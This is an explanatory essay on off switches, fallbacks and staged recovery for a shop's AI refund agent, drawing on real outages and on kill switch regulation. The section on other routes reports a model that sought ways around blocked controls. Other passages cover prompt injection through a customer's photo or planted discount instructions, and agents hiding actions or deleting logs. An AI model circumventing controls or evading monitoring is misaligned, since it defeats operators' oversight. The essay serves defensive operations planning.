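Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, according to Gabrielson, partly because they are hard to test. For example, a program that runs out of memory could switch to a second way of obtaining it, but to test the switch, an engineer has to make the machine run short of memory at exactly the right moment. When a service runs on many machines, the engineer may have to make several fail together.

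The fallback improves the odds of success, but it can also fail. It can add load when the system is least able to handle it. For example, a program that falls back to disk for memory slows down and competes with everything else that uses the disk. And because the fallback rarely runs, a bug in it can stay hidden for years, until the engineers who wrote it have forgotten how it works.

Gabrielson also asks why a company would use a worse mechanism when something is already going wrong. If the fallback were as good as the main mechanism, the company would use it all the time.

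His main example is an Amazon outage from about 2001. The retail website had begun to show a shipping estimate beside every product, and some pages listed 25 or more products. The estimates came from a supply chain database that couldn't keep up with so many requests, so engineers put a cache, a store of recent answers, on each web server. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

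This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the web servers stopped serving pages while they waited for it to respond, so the whole site went down. Amazon's fulfilment centres depended on the same database, and they stopped work worldwide until engineers fixed the problem. Without the fallback, customers would only have gone without shipping estimates.

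The engineers had built the cache because the database couldn't handle the traffic, but their fallback sent that same traffic to the database. A test on one server would have passed, since the database could easily handle one server's queries.

Gabrielson would rather make the main mechanism reliable, or let the calling program handle the error, than build a fallback. Another option is to deliver data before it is needed. AWS sends credentials to its rented servers in advance, and they stay valid for many hours, so a short failure of the delivery system does no harm. Long validity is a drawback for a refund tool, though, because an operator who wants to stop the agent needs its credential to stop working quickly.

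The argument rests on a detailed account of one outage and Amazon's general experience, and it doesn't count the fallbacks that worked. Successful fallbacks attract little attention, so engineers probably remember the failures better. Gabrielson also accepts that some fallbacks are necessary outside software. When an airport's display boards fail, staff have to write flight times on whiteboards, even if that works badly. The shop's reviewers are a fallback of this kind.

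### Amazon's later advice for agents

AWS's guidance on switching off agent capabilities seems to recommend the opposite. AWS tells developers to define a fallback for every capability they can switch off, and lists omitting one as a common mistake. For example, semantic search can fall back to keyword search, and complex reasoning to simpler rules.

AWS's general guidance in *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests serving slightly old data or built-in default settings when a dependency fails. But it also advises developers to generally avoid fallbacks, and to test any path used after a failure and keep it much simpler than the main one.

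The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because deliberately switching off a component differs from falling back automatically under overload. Amazon's web servers all changed behaviour within moments, during a failure, without anyone deciding that they should. When an operator disables the refund tool, the website, order database and payment service are usually working, and the operator can estimate the extra load in advance, at 300 requests a day. The main mechanism is also causing harm, so the shop can't simply keep it running while engineers improve it.

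A fallback that does less is also safer than one that does the same job another way. The shop's form only saves requests, and saving 300 short records a day can't overload anything. Overload becomes a risk at the next step, when staff have to pay the refunds, because the reviewers, like Amazon's database, can't handle the full load. The shop should therefore treat the form as the fallback and the reviewers as a limited resource.

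An automatic trigger makes the shop's situation more like the Amazon case, particularly during a holiday rush, when it could disable refunds and send everyone to staff at their busiest. The form protects against this too, as long as the software doesn't also open a live chat with staff for every refused refund.

AWS's guidance for agents recommends testing fallbacks alongside the main code and checking that the results are acceptable, not just free of errors. Gabrielson goes further and wants an essential fallback to run in production as often as possible. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* supports his advice, warning that an unused code path often doesn't work. It recommends regularly running a few servers near overload to exercise their reduced mode.

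### Fifteen refunds a day through the fallback

The shop can follow Gabrielson's advice by sending a random 5% of its small refunds (15 a day) through the fallback. For these customers, the gateway blocks the agent's refund call, the form saves the request, and a member of staff reviews it and pays any approved refund. This takes 1.5 of the reviewers' six spare hours. Once both mechanisms run continuously and the company trusts both, Gabrielson would call the arrangement failover rather than fallback.

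Using the fallback every day exposes ordinary faults, such as an expired staff login or a form that loses the order number. Suppose 15 refunds a day go through the fallback and one in ten fails, perhaps because one bank rejects payments made by staff. At least one refund will then fail on 79% of days. A fault that affects one refund in a hundred has a 14% chance of appearing on a given day and a 99% chance of appearing within a month.

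The gateway can also record the agent's request before refusing the call. If staff decide each case without seeing that request, the shop gets 15 independent checks of the agent each day, which can replace the daily sample of refunds it would otherwise grade.

The daily share also gives the shop a baseline for the number of small refunds that reach staff, which is one of its warning signals. AWS recommends an alarm when fallback use rises above its usual level.

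Fifteen cases don't test the fallback under a full load. Once a quarter, the shop could disable automatic refunds for two hours on an ordinary afternoon. About 25 requests would reach the form and need 2.5 hours of review, which fits into the day's spare time. The exercise would also test the emergency rule, which refuses everyone and so isn't used for the daily 5%.

### When the switch itself fails

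Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, caused an outage on 5 December 2025 when it disabled an internal testing tool with a kill switch. Engineers were raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. They disabled the tool because it didn't support the new limit and nobody needed it at the time (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule that runs a second set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly, but a years-old bug made it look for the rule's results, which didn't exist. Websites that accounted for 28% of the traffic the company served began to return errors. The change reached the whole network within about a minute. Automated alerts fired three minutes after the outage began, and the outage lasted 25 minutes.

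The engineers had followed the standard procedure, but their earlier successes with the switch did not cover this use. Similarly, a shop that has practiced disabling only its refund tool doesn't know what will happen when it disables its email tool. The agent's software might wait for a delivery receipt and freeze every chat.

Cloudflare says most changes to its settings now reach a small part of its network first, and software reverses them if problems appear. Rolling out an emergency stop this gradually would delay it, and with no cap in force, each minute of delay would cost the shop up to $3,600. The shop can avoid the delay by testing each off switch on a small share of conversations during a quiet period, then applying that exact change everywhere at once in an emergency.

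The configuration service that holds the switch can also go down. Cloudflare's systems now use the last working configuration where they can. If none is available, they fail open or closed, depending on which does less harm.

The same sequence suits the shop. An agent that last read "refunds on" should probably keep issuing refunds, because an outage of the configuration service is weak evidence of a refund fault. An agent that last read "refunds off" must keep them off. A restart is the risky case. Suppose an operator disables refunds at 2:00, the configuration service fails at 3:00, and a server restarts at 3:10 with no saved setting. If the program's built-in default is "on", refunds resume during the incident. The default for refunds should therefore be "off", while order lookups can default to "on".

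Keeping the last setting is acceptable only if operators have another way to stop refunds while the service is down. They could revoke the agent's credential at the payment service, provided they can log in there without relying on the failed systems.

### Who may switch off, and who may restore

Switching off a tool should require less authority than restoring it. An unnecessary switch-off costs the shop about $150 an hour, while restoring a faulty tool can cost $3,000 an hour even with the cap in force. The shop could let anyone on duty disable refunds but require two people to restore them, at least one of whom can explain the cause of the problem. The agent should not have permission to do either.

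An operator should be able to switch off refunds without first explaining the fault. AWS's *REL05-BP07 Implement emergency levers* (2022) states that operators can use these levers before anyone knows the root cause, and recommends fixed criteria for activating and deactivating them.

A switch should be easy to reach only if staff have practised using it and its side effects are small. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a global YouTube outage in 2016 when Google's engineers tried a risky way of shedding traffic. It didn't fix the outage and caused a cascading failure. They conclude that the risk of a remedy should match the severity of the problem.

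Staff also need instructions they can reach during a failure. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends a written procedure that includes the conditions for starting it, the manual steps, the credentials, primary and backup contacts, and the criteria for returning to automation. AWS advises keeping the procedure outside the agent's systems, with offline copies. Google had a similar problem with its communications in February 2017, when a fault logged millions of people out of their accounts and the teams handling it had planned to coordinate through Google's own chat and video services.

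Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could lock out the engineers who had to fix it. Only a few people could use the emergency access route. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it on 7 April 2026. AWS recommends talking through the emergency procedure every quarter and carrying it out twice a year outside production. A small company could make its drill harder by telling the most experienced operator not to help.

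Every use of a switch should leave a record of who used it, when, why, and which cases it affected. The record should also name an owner and a time for review. Otherwise the shop may forget that refunds are off, at a cost of about $3,600 a day. When the review time comes, the software should alert the owner instead of restoring the tool, because the fault may still be there.

Operators can also forget to turn a protection back on. AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback* describes a service that reverses a configuration change if an alarm fires during the rollout, unless someone has disabled the alarm's actions. An operator who disables them to silence a noisy alarm during one incident can therefore leave the next change without automatic rollback.

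Customers need regular updates after the first message. During incidents, Cloudflare now posts updates at predictable intervals, such as every 30 or 60 minutes, even when nothing has changed. For refunds, a daily message is probably enough. It should tell customers whether the promised date still holds, so that fewer of them write again.

A fallback that relies on people gets worse if they lose practice. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. It compares this to a pilot's ability to fly by hand when the automation cuts out. The shop lacks the capacity to do this, but the 15 small refunds its staff decide each day, nearly four per person, at least keep them in practice. Without those, a reviewer hired after the agent's launch might never have decided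 a small refund.

### Restoring refunds in stages

To recover from a cascading failure, Google advises fixing whatever started it, admitting perhaps 1% of traffic, and increasing traffic gradually once the servers are healthy. If the cause is still there, the failure may return with the traffic. The shop's engineers should therefore test whether a suspicious edit caused the extra refunds. They should run the bad prompt in a test system and check that the extra refunds appear, then restore the old prompt and check that they stop. The survey of agent engineering describes a similar sequence for releases, in which teams replay past cases, run a small live trial, get an independent review and then release more widely.

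| Stage | Automatic refunds | Continue when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None; the tool only reports what it would pay | No replay proposes an extra refund, and honest claims still succeed | Any replay proposes an extra refund |
| Small share | 5%, about 15 a day | A full day passes without an extra refund | One customer gets an extra refund |
| Full traffic with heavy checking | All 300 a day, with 60 checked | At most 4 of 150 checked refunds are wrong | A fifth checked refund is wrong, or refunds pass $1,500 in an hour |

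The replay uses the 280 or so conversations from the 40-minute fault. The shop should run each one several times, because the agent can behave differently on the same input. The replay also has to use the order records from before the fault. The faulty agent has already refunded those orders in the current records, so even the bad prompt might propose no refunds. The replay should also include ordinary conversations, since otherwise an agent that refuses every refund would pass.

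The small share protects against another large fault. If the bad prompt were somehow still active, it would affect a conversation about every three minutes, and the shop would notice almost at once. But 15 correct refunds reveal little about small faults. As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about:

3 ÷ n

For 15 cases that is 20%. The shop needs about 150 clean cases to rule out an error rate above 2%.

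Requiring no errors in 150 cases would be too strict, because an agent that is normally wrong 1% of the time would fail 78% of the time. If the shop allows up to four errors, that agent passes 98% of the time, and an agent that is wrong 5% of the time passes only 13% of the time.

The shop can do these 150 checks without holding back most of its traffic. Reviewers can check 60 refunds a day, so they need two and a half days whether the agent is paying 60 refunds a day or all 300. Limiting the agent to 60 a day for that time would make another 600 customers wait, which would cost about $7,200 at the earlier estimate of $12 each. At full traffic, an agent with a 5% error rate would make 12 more wrong refunds a day than normal, which would cost about $1,800 over the same period. The shop should therefore move to full traffic soon after checks on a small share of traffic have ruled out a large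 fault. A company whose agent might leak customers' data should move more slowly, because it can't recover leaked data.

Missing evidence should also stop the return to service. AWS's rollback service reverses a change when an alarm fires or has too little data to be evaluated. If the reviewers were too busy to check any refunds on the day the component handled a small share of them, the shop should repeat that day's trial.

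The saved requests need a separate plan. Suppose refunds were off for five days and 1,200 small requests, worth $72,000 in total, are waiting. The cap of $27,000 in any 24 hours leaves $9,000 a day beyond normal business, enough for 150 old requests, so the agent would take eight days to clear them. Raising the cap would speed this up, but the restored agent has just had a serious fault and has little record since. Borrowed staff could instead pay some of the old requests, using the same identifiers as the agent so that no customer is refunded twice.

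## Disabling one part or stopping the whole system

When the online shop disables only its refund tool, about 9,500 other conversations a day carry on. A *full shutdown* stops the whole agent, so it would end those too. Disabling one capability is the better choice if four things are true:

- The operator can tell which capability is doing the harm.
- The fault does harm only through that capability.
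- The remaining capabilities are worth keeping.
- The agent can't reach the same harmful result by another route.

### Finding the harmful capability

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after a software fault on 1 August 2012, and its engineers made the fault worse while trying to fix it. The SEC, the US markets regulator, described the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges, ran on eight servers. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, which still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

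The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on the old function. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran the old function, which kept sending orders to the market after a customer's order was filled, because Knight had moved the counting step in 2005 without retesting the rest of the function. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

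Knight's staff made the problem worse by trying a natural first fix, removing the latest change. They took the new code off the seven servers where it worked, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run the old function too. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute over the whole 45 minutes. The order does not include a separate figure for losses after the removal.

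Knight could have stopped the harmful orders without finding their cause by disconnecting the router, since they all left through it. Much of Knight's business might have continued, because the router handled roughly 1% of US share trading and the whole firm about 10%. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

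An operator therefore needs to know where the harm leaves the system, which is usually easier to find than the cause. The shop's payment records show thousands of extra refunds, which is enough reason to disable the refund tool before anyone traces the fault to the prompt.

It can be hard to identify even which part of a system is sending out the unwanted actions. Knight's unwanted shares built up in an account that also held shares from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error with the old function, but Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The shop can make the source of a refund easier to find by giving each tool a separate credential, so that the payment service's records show which tool made it.

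Knight is a single case, and it involved ordinary software. Knight's engineers could in principle have found the fault by comparing the eighth server with the other seven. When a language model starts to misjudge refunds, engineers may have no such comparison to make, so it is more important that they can stop the harm before diagnosing the fault.

### Faults that affect more than one tool

How far a fault can spread depends on its source. In the case of the bad prompt edit, the shop's refund tool works as its programmers intended, but the fault is in the instructions, which the model reads before it calls any tool. Disabling refunds stops the known harm, but the edit may also have changed what the agent writes in its emails.

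| Source of the fault | What it can affect | Narrowest reasonable stop |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the refund tool's own code | Refunds only | The refund tool |
| A wrong returns policy in the search results | Refunds, and any answer about returns | The refund tool and the document |
| Instructions hidden in one customer's photo | Every tool, in one conversation | That conversation |
| A bad prompt edit or a new model version | Every tool, in every conversation | The refund tool at once, then the whole agent if the other tools fail a test |

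Against the hidden instructions, ending the one conversation works better than disabling refunds for everyone. It takes every tool away from the attacker and does not affect other customers. Disabling refunds would leave the attacker with the email tool and deny honest customers their refunds. If the same photo turns up in many conversations, the operator can block photos.

After a bad prompt edit, the shop can check the other tools in a few minutes. Its test customer can ask about a parcel's location and a returns deadline and request a confirmation email, and a program can compare the results with the shop's records. Passing these checks would be a reason to leave the chat running while engineers look further, though it wouldn't prove that the edit changed nothing else.

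### What the rest is worth

The operator can apply the shop's rule for disabling a tool to everything still running, using the chance that the fault has spread to the other tools. The agent handles about 400 conversations an hour unrelated to refunds. If each customer who gets a form instead of an answer costs the shop $1, switching off the other tools costs $400 an hour. If the fault would give all of these customers a wrong delivery date, at a cost of $2 each, the harm would be $800 an hour, and the operator should keep the agent running unless the chance that the fault has spread is above 50%. If the fault would instead send each customer's address to a stranger, at a cost of perhaps $50 each, the harm would be $20,000 an hour and the threshold would drop to 2%.

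Disabling one tool can also make the rest of the agent less useful, or even harmful. The agent can answer most questions without its refund tool, but without its order lookup it would still reply and could only guess where a parcel is. A confident guess may be worse than giving the customer a form to fill in. Before any incident, the shop should decide for each tool whether the agent is still useful without it. If not, the switch for that tool should stop the whole agent.

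### Other routes to the same result

A model can sometimes use a general-purpose tool, such as a browser, to do what a disabled tool did, and some models are more likely than others to try. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an internal model built to work alone for long periods often looked for another way when a control blocked it, where earlier models had given up.

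With such a model, an operator who disables one tool after another may always act too late. OpenAI paused all internal use of the model. The company built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews a session's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

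OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. OpenAI tested its own model and published no catch rate, so this is weak evidence of how well such a monitor would work elsewhere. Pausing a single session is still useful, because it closes every route open to that session without interrupting the others.

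The shop can look for other routes before it needs to disable anything. In a copy of its systems, it could switch off the refund tool, give the agent 100 ordinary refund requests, and check the payment records and outgoing emails for attempts to get the money moved some other way. If it finds none, it can rule out the agent making such attempts on more than about 3% of requests. With 300 small refund requests a day, there could still be up to about nine attempts daily. The result applies only to the model tested, so the shop should repeat the test when it changes models.

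### Signs that call for a full shutdown

An operator should stop the whole agent in any of these situations:

- Harm is coming through several tools, and nobody can quickly remove the common cause.
- The agent keeps trying to get a blocked result by other means. One retry of the same call doesn't count.
- The agent interferes with its monitoring or its off switch, or hides its actions from them.
- The harm continues after the operator disables the tool. The gateway may then be failing for other tools too.
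- Nobody can identify the tool, and each minute of searching costs more than a minute without the agent.

A large loss is a reason to act faster, but it does not by itself justify stopping the whole system. Without a cap, the bad prompt edit costs the shop $216,000 an hour, but all of the money leaves through one tool that the operator can switch off. If an agent deletes its own log entries, the operator should stop the whole agent even if it has cost nothing so far, because disabling a single tool safely depends on records and controls that the agent may have altered.

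When the source of a loss is unclear, briefly stopping the whole agent can be cheap. Stopping it costs the shop about $550 an hour, $400 for ordinary conversations and $150 for refunds. Ten minutes costs about $92, which the shop would lose to the uncapped fault in under two seconds. The operator can stop everything, check the payment records, and then restore the tools that had no part in the loss. An agent that helps dispatch ambulances would need a different plan, because ten minutes without it could do more harm than the fault.

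As when disabling a single tool, the operator also has to pause queued refunds and any other agents working on the same requests. The operator should save the logs before restarting anything.

### When the only switch is a total one

A company can make the opposite mistake and build only a switch that stops the whole agent. With the hourly cap in force, disabling refunds costs $150 an hour and is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above 5%. Stopping the whole agent costs $550 an hour, which raises the threshold to about 18%. The shop's best alert is for refunds above $1,500 in an hour, and 14% of these alerts indicate a real fault. An operator who can disable refunds should therefore do so at once, while one who can only stop the whole agent should wait for more evidence, even though the fault may be real.

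People probably hesitate longer than this arithmetic justifies, because everyone notices when the support chat stops working, and the operator has to explain any false alarm. This is hard to document, and Knight is not good evidence for it, because the SEC found that procedures were missing, not that staff held back because of the cost.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users instead of only foreign nationals. The department lifted the restrictions later that month, and Anthropic brought the models back.

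Anthropic had a working off switch but couldn't tell which users it had to cut off. A company can prepare for this by listing the groups it might have to exclude, such as customers in one country or users of one feature, and checking that its software can identify them.

Disabling one part can also make staff think an incident is over when it isn't. The operator disables refunds, the alert clears, and staff go home while the agent keeps emailing customers wrong information. The shop could decide in advance that if any harm continues five minutes after the narrow stop, whoever is on duty stops the whole agent without further discussion. Staff would then still try the narrow stop first, but couldn't spend 45 minutes attempting one repair after another.

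### What products offer

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found documented pause or stop controls for 20. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents) had no documented stop option although they carry out tasks autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, a company's only options are to stop all its agents or withdraw the deployment. Users of two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene once a task had begun.

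Staufer and colleagues based these findings on public information and whatever demos they could try, and ran no experiments. The findings may therefore include stop buttons that don't work and omit ones that aren't documented. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The figures also concern stopping an agent while it works, so they don't show whether a company can disable one tool across every conversation.

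The index covers products up to the end of 2025, and finer controls have since become easier to buy. AWS's gateway, on general sale since March 2026, can forbid a single action. ServiceNow, whose software runs business processes for large companies, promotes a graduated response. *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports an interview with Bhakti Pitre, a vice president at the company, who would pause and investigate an agent that merely stops producing results. ServiceNow can also reduce overly broad permissions, and it maps the business processes that depend on each agent so that an operator can see what stopping it would interrupt.

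Pitre would "pull the plug" on an agent that is allowed to give 10% discounts but starts giving 100% discounts because an attacker has planted instructions. A gateway that enforced the 10% limit would have refused those discounts without stopping the agent. But an attacker who controls the agent can also misuse its other tools, so stopping the agent completely is reasonable, at least for the affected conversations.

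The interview contains no measurements of how quickly or reliably these controls work. Anthony points out that no single provider sees every layer an agent touches, from the user's device to the gateway. A company may therefore have to change settings in several vendors' products to disable one capability.

### What rules require

The most specific legal requirement, the SEC's market access rule, covers only stockbrokers. It requires controls that block orders above preset financial limits before they reach the market. Knight broke this rule. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits. Knight ended the 45 minutes with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

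Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty. When the SEC (2013) announced it, SEC official Daniel Hawke said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. That amounts to estimating each component's blast radius, and no equivalent rule requires this for a shop's refund agent.

NIST, the US standards agency, offers broader but voluntary guidance in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation should be able to bypass or deactivate an AI system that doesn't perform as intended, and should make named people responsible for doing so. That item covers whole systems, but NIST's accompanying playbook, also voluntary, extends the advice to components, so a company that follows it would prepare to switch off a single tool. The playbook also suggests planning backups and setting thresholds in advance.

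The European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. These provisions cover a single output and the whole system, but they don't mention disabling one capability. A company might disable one tool as a way to "intervene in the operation", but it would still have to be able to stop the whole system.

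Stopping in a "safe state" matters when an agent acts in several steps. If the shop's agent has cancelled an order but has not yet refunded it, an immediate halt leaves the customer without the kettle or the money. To stop safely, the system would first finish the refund, reinstate the order or pass the case to a member of staff.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A refund agent probably belongs to neither group.

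US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take office in January.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a duty to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down an AI system, and a graduated response that runs from a slowdown to a full shutdown. The bill itself, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require less. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland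 Security would have to consider measures such as throttling, disabling a single capability, and moving to a backup or an earlier version, but could decide not to require them.

The Secretary could also order a company to act after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. Such incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The first two are also good reasons for a much smaller company to stop its whole agent.

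The bill covers only systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu's office presents it partly as a response to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so it is doubtful whether the bill would have covered it.

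The shop is far too small for the bill to regulate, but an order to its model provider could stop its agent. The provider would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force throughout. The shop should therefore plan for about a week without its usual model, when it would have to handle all 10,000 daily conversations another way. It could save every request in a form, or run the agent on another company's model if it had already tested that model with the same prompt and tools.
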